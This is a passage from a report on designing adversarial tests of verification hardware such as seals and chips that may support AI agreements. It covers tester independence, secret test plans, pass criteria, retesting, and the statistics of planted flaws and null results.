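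The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payments. The auditors also had a simpler job than breakers do. A second visit can expose a false pollution reading, but it is much harder to show that a breaker missed a flaw they should have found. A programme that copies the payment system therefore needs a substitute for the repeat visits, and planted flaws are the best candidate.

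Brundage and colleagues point out that even a fixed fee leaves some pressure on an auditor, who may expect a favourable result to bring more work. At the second-highest of their four levels of assurance, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. They note that other professions see a threat to independence when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but they doubt that auditors of leading AI companies could stay below that limit. Testers of verification hardware will have even fewer customers, and many will depend on one sponsor, so it is even more important that this sponsor is not the hardware's builder.

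### Secrecy, access and budget

The test plan should stay hidden from the builder, because a leak can make the result worthless, as it did at Y-12. Brundage and colleagues ask for test environments in which the audited company cannot observe or influence the tests. Safety staff at the test site may need to know part of the plan, but they should not report to the builder. Breakers could also give the verifier a sealed copy of the plan before they start, so that the verifier can check later whether they tried everything in it.

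Breakers should have the full design and plenty of spare units, because a host state may have the drawings and copies to practise on. The Los Alamos assessors, by contrast, received only a single seal. Breakers who study the drawings may adopt the designers' assumptions. To reduce this risk, one or two breakers could work without the drawings for the first few weeks and write down their ideas for attacks before seeing what attacks the designers expected.

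If the builder withholds part of the design, the report should say so. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. For hardware, this would mean assuming that the prover controls any chip the breakers could not examine.

The budget should match the adversary the sponsor claims to test against. Five people working for six months supply 2.5 person-years. RAND's strongest category of attacker has about 1,000 specialists, who would supply 2,000 person-years in two years, or 800 times as much. Access to drawings and spare units closes part of this gap, but a sponsor who can afford only the small team should name a weaker adversary in the test's conclusions. Such a test could usefully conclude that the hardware resists a skilled criminal group that has the drawings, but claiming that it resists a state would be misleading on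 that budget.

### Scope and pass criteria

The test should cover the supply chain, the installation and the people who operate the device. The typewriter implants and many kinds of attack on seals depended on one of these. Brundage and colleagues describe the general mistake of judging a whole system by one of its parts.

They also show how much an AI audit could depend on verification hardware. At their highest level of audit, an auditor might rely on signed statements from chips to confirm that a company had obeyed restrictions, even if the company was trying to cheat. They have agreements between the United States and China in mind, but consider this level infeasible today. An audit at the level below would miss a compromised hardware supply chain. An auditor who relies on a signed statement also relies on everyone who had access to the chip before it signed.

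A small budget may not cover all of these requirements. The National Academies committee distinguished three levels of checking: comprehensive; focused, which examines the most critical functions in depth; and limited, which gives little assurance. It said the scope should depend on the consequences of a missed error, but observed that deadlines and tight budgets push managers to cut it. A sponsor who has to economise should choose focused checking and list what the breakers did not examine.

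The sponsor should set the pass criteria before the test. Otherwise, people who want the device to pass can reinterpret the results. Alameda County's consultants, for instance, could call weaknesses in Sequoia's system low risk by relying on the county's procedures. A written criterion would have made clear beforehand whether those procedures counted toward a pass.

For an electronic seal, the criterion might be that the seal fails if testers who have the drawings and 30 days alone with it can open it without the site inspection detecting this in more than one attempt out of ten. This specifies the testers' access, the inspection and the tolerable failure rate. It also avoids rewarding a weak team for finding nothing, if the sponsor sets a separate standard for the team.

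Testers should be free to choose their attacks even when the criteria are fixed. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and standards of success in advance, as scientists do when they register a study. But they also want auditors to choose their own methods and widen their inquiry if something unexpected appears. They consider loosely structured red-teaming essential for finding new kinds of flaw.

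### Reports, repairs and renewed tests

Breakers should send a formal report to the verifier and the builder at the same time. Voting machine vendors, by contrast, could keep laboratory reports confidential. Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company correct factual errors at set points, and would put its objections and the auditors' answers on record. This procedure is fair to a builder whose device works as specified, and it makes pressure on the breakers visible. The report should also list every exclusion and the reason for it.

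Testers should attack the hardware again after each repair, which sponsors of seal assessments hardly ever paid for. The verifier should set aside money for the retest in the original contract, because a builder who has just paid for a repair will be reluctant to pay someone to try to break it.

Results also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that name the conditions on which they depend and lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. For verification hardware, any of these events should trigger another test:

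- The builder changes a component, a program, a supplier or a factory.
- The inspectorate changes how its staff install or check the device.
- Someone publishes an attack on a similar device.
- Someone steals the drawings, or a device goes missing for a time.
- New tools make attacks much cheaper.
- A fixed period ends, even if nothing else has happened.

At least every second renewal should go to a team that has never tested the device and uses different methods. Renewal alone is not enough, since Infineon's library went through about 80 evaluations and none of them found the flaw.

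### What a null result is worth

When good breakers find nothing, a verifier should become less worried about flaws, but often not by much. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the hardware has a flaw that the stated adversary could exploit. Let *q* be the probability that the breakers would find such a flaw if it existed. They can come back with nothing in two ways. Either the flaw exists and they miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − *p*. The sum of the two is 1 − *pq*, so the probability that the flaw exists after a null result is

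*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a null result, *q* = 0.1 | After a null result, *q* = 0.5 | After a null result, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

If a verifier starts out 80% sure that a device has a flaw, and a team with a 50% chance of finding it finds nothing, the verifier should still be 67% sure. If the team had a 90% chance, the figure falls to 29%. Getting down to 5% would take a team with about a 99% chance, which no sponsor could honestly claim for a complicated device.

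A second null result helps if the new team uses different methods from the first. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the hardware has a flaw, and each team has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. One null result would lower the verifier's estimate to about 67%. A second, independent null result would lower it to 50%, because the two teams together would have a 75% chance of finding the flaw. If the second team only repeated the first team's methods, the estimate would stay near 67%.

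Johnston believed that every device has vulnerabilities. This amounts to setting *p* at 100%, so the formula gives 100% however good the breakers are. Most people would start lower, but two rival governments are unlikely to agree on a figure. The breakers should therefore concentrate their report on evidence about *q*, their chance of finding a flaw, and let each government supply its own *p*.

### Measuring breakers with planted flaws

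The most direct way to estimate *q* is to plant flaws and count how many the breakers find. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used planted flaws in a contest from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, teams built autonomous systems that used large language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in real programs.

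The organisers inserted 70 flaws into 54 million lines of code, and the teams found 54 of the flaws, or 77%, officials said on a DARPA podcast. The teams repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, according to DARPA's published results. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, those 18 would be 77% of a total of about 23, leaving about five undiscovered. The 77% is the teams' combined score, so it overstates what most of them could have done alone.

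Results for chips are less encouraging. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) analyses a contest in which the organisers put bugs into the design of a chip called Pulpissimo. The contestants missed many of them. One of the two bugs that most teams caught was in the debugging interface, where they had expected trouble and looked first. Manual inspection found only nine of the 16 bugs that spanned more than one part of the chip. The contestants missed another bug because they read the hardware code without considering how the hardware would interact with its firmware.

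A team's score depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose breakers find nine of ten planted software flaws but only one of five physical ones. Their overall score is 67%, but for a verifier worried mainly about physical tampering, the relevant figure is 20%. If this team then found no physical flaw in a device, an 80% suspicion that it had one would fall only to 76%.

Testing with only a few planted flaws also leaves wide margins of error. A team that finds eight of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, at the 95% confidence level. If a verifier initially put the probability of a real flaw at 80% and this team found none, the revised probability could be anywhere from 9% to 69%. If the team had found 40 of 50 planted flaws, that range would narrow to between 29% and 57%. Fifty realistic flaws would be expensive to make for a physical device, so most programmes will have to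 accept a rough estimate.

Someone outside both teams should plant the flaws and keep their number secret, or the breakers may stop when they have found them all. The planter should use spare units and destroy them afterwards, because a cheating host could exploit a planted flaw that reached a real site. Breakers may also notice signs of recent work, such as fresh solder, and find the planted flaw without the skill to find a natural one. To guard against this, the planter can make harmless changes to other units.

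People who plant flaws can use only ideas they already have, so a high score shows that the breakers were competent against familiar kinds of attack. Their chance of discovering something new is probably lower. Contests at least give sponsors practised people and examples. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a series of contests, held alongside academic conferences, in which contestants can see a chip's design and look for weaknesses. They concentrate on designs before manufacture, so someone would still have to develop an equivalent for seals, enclosures and cables.

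### What overlap between two teams can show

If two teams search for flaws separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) recounts that Petersen used it in 1896 for fish entering a Danish fjord.

Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 10 flaws are also about half of all the flaws there are, so the total is about 20. In general,

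*N* ≈ (*A* × *B*) / *C*

where *A* and *B* are the numbers that each team found and *C* is the number on both lists. Here, 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four are still undiscovered.

Webster and Kemp show that this simple formula can be misleading when the numbers are small, and they derive a better one for searches in which both teams look for everything. The expected number of missed flaws is

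(*A* − *C* + 1)(*B* − *C* + 1) / *C*

In the example, this comes to 7 × 5 / 6, or about 5.8. Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 5.3. The two teams might therefore have missed anywhere from one flaw to ten, and the sponsor should not treat "about 20" as a count.

Shared methods make the estimate too low. Suppose the device has 40 flaws, 20 in its software and 20 in its supply chain, and both teams look only at software. They could find 12 and 10 flaws, with six in common, and the formula would again give 20. Webster and Kemp warn that if some items are much harder to find than the rest, both searchers may miss nearly all of them and overestimate how thorough they were. In such cases they consider the result a lower bound, which they think is better than no estimate.

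Using different methods causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If one team finds 12 flaws, mostly in software, the other finds 10, mostly physical, and only one is on both lists, the formula gives a total of 120. A sponsor who wants to find as many flaws as possible should hire teams with different skills, but this makes their overlap nearly useless for estimating the total. One solution is to compare the lists separately for each kind of flaw, if both teams have looked for every kind.

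More teams would improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. More elaborate models allow for differences in testers' skill and in how hard each flaw is to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six batches of software test reports contain 12 different bugs. Seven of the bugs each appear in only one batch, which suggests that many others have not been found, and the model predicts a total of 24. Few hardware programmes can afford six teams, but a sponsor could ask the members of one team to search separately for the first week and then compare their lists.

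All the searchers must attack the same version of the device. The sponsor can't compare the advisers' list of flaws from the design stage with the final team's list, because the builder will have fixed most of what the advisers found.

### What repeated trials can show

Breakers can also repeat one attack many times to measure how often the verifier detects it. Suppose they try to feed false power readings to a monitoring system 30 times, and it raises an alarm every time. As with Lucid's location target, this result sets only an upper limit on the miss rate. The limit is 9.5% at 95% confidence, because a system that missed 9.5% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 30 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the system had missed one of the 30, the limit would be about 15%. The trials should use different units and different people, because 30 attempts by one technician on one device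 may all fail for the same reason.

This limit applies only to the attack the breakers tried. A system that catches every false power reading might still miss a hidden cable. Spreading the 30 attempts over ten kinds of attack would not solve the problem, since three trials of each would show very little. The breakers should first explore many attacks, then use most of their repeated trials on the few that came closest to succeeding.

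Statistics from ordinary product testing can be misleading for verification hardware, because ordinary users meet defects by chance while an attacker searches for a rare defect and then uses it every time. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the chance that a user meets an unreported defect by dividing the number of defects met exactly once by the total number of encounters. In simulations with 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29%, slightly above the true 28%. The paper suggests testing until an upper limit on this risk falls below what the maker can tolerate. That is sensible for ordinary users, but the limit does not apply to an attacker.

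### Cost, delay and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. These figures are for auditing AI companies but are a reasonable guide to what teams of scarce specialists cost, and hardware tests also use up equipment. Testing can still cost far less than replacing a flawed device at hundreds of sites.

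Delay may be harder to accept than cost, especially when governments have announced a date. If a test takes 12 weeks, a repair 16 and a retest six, the programme needs 34 weeks. Allowing only the first 12 is enough only if the breakers find nothing serious. The sponsor should plan for at least one repair and let someone who did not promise the date decide whether to postpone.

Hostile testing also produces working attacks that could leak. Suppose each person who knows an attack has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. If 20 people know it, the chance of a leak within five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five people, it is about 22%. This is a reason to limit who sees the details of each attack. Companies do something similar in mergers, when a small group sees a rival's confidential data and stays out of related business decisions. The risk of a leak doesn't justify avoiding testing,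 because the flaw exists whether or not a friendly team finds it.

### What a small programme should keep first

A programme that can fund only one small team cannot meet every requirement in full, but several cost almost nothing. The sponsor can choose and pay the breakers itself, hide the plan, write down the pass criteria and insist on a full report. These steps should come first, because without them even an expensive test may not produce reliable results.

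The drawings, spare units and a retest are next in importance. The programme should reserve time for the retest, even if this shortens the first attack. Eight weeks of attack followed by two weeks of testing the repaired device will usually help the verifier more than ten weeks of attack and an untested repair.

| Requirement | Small programme | Before a treaty relies on the device |
|---|---|---|
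| Appointment and funding | The sponsor chooses and pays | Each party can appoint a team, paid from a fund the builder cannot cut |
| Hidden plan | Yes | Yes, with a sealed copy for the verifier |
| Design access and spare units | Full drawings and about ten units | Full drawings, source code and enough units to destroy dozens |
| Budget | A few people for two or three months, testing against a weak adversary | Several teams over a year or more, some with government experience |
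| Scope | One important claim, in depth | The device, its supply chain, its installation and its operators |
| Pass criteria | One page, before the test | Agreed by both parties |
| Report | Full report, including effort and exclusions | The same, with a public summary |
| Retest | The original team, on the repaired flaws | The original team and a new one |
| Renewal | After any change to the design | After any of the listed triggers |
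| Evidence of the team's skill | Five to ten planted flaws | Dozens of planted flaws of several kinds |

A small programme can postpone the second team, the long series of repeated trials and the supply-chain exercises, but it should not substitute a cheap test for them when the stakes rise. The sponsor can prevent this by stating in the first report which adversary the team represented and which decisions the result can support, such as funding a better prototype.
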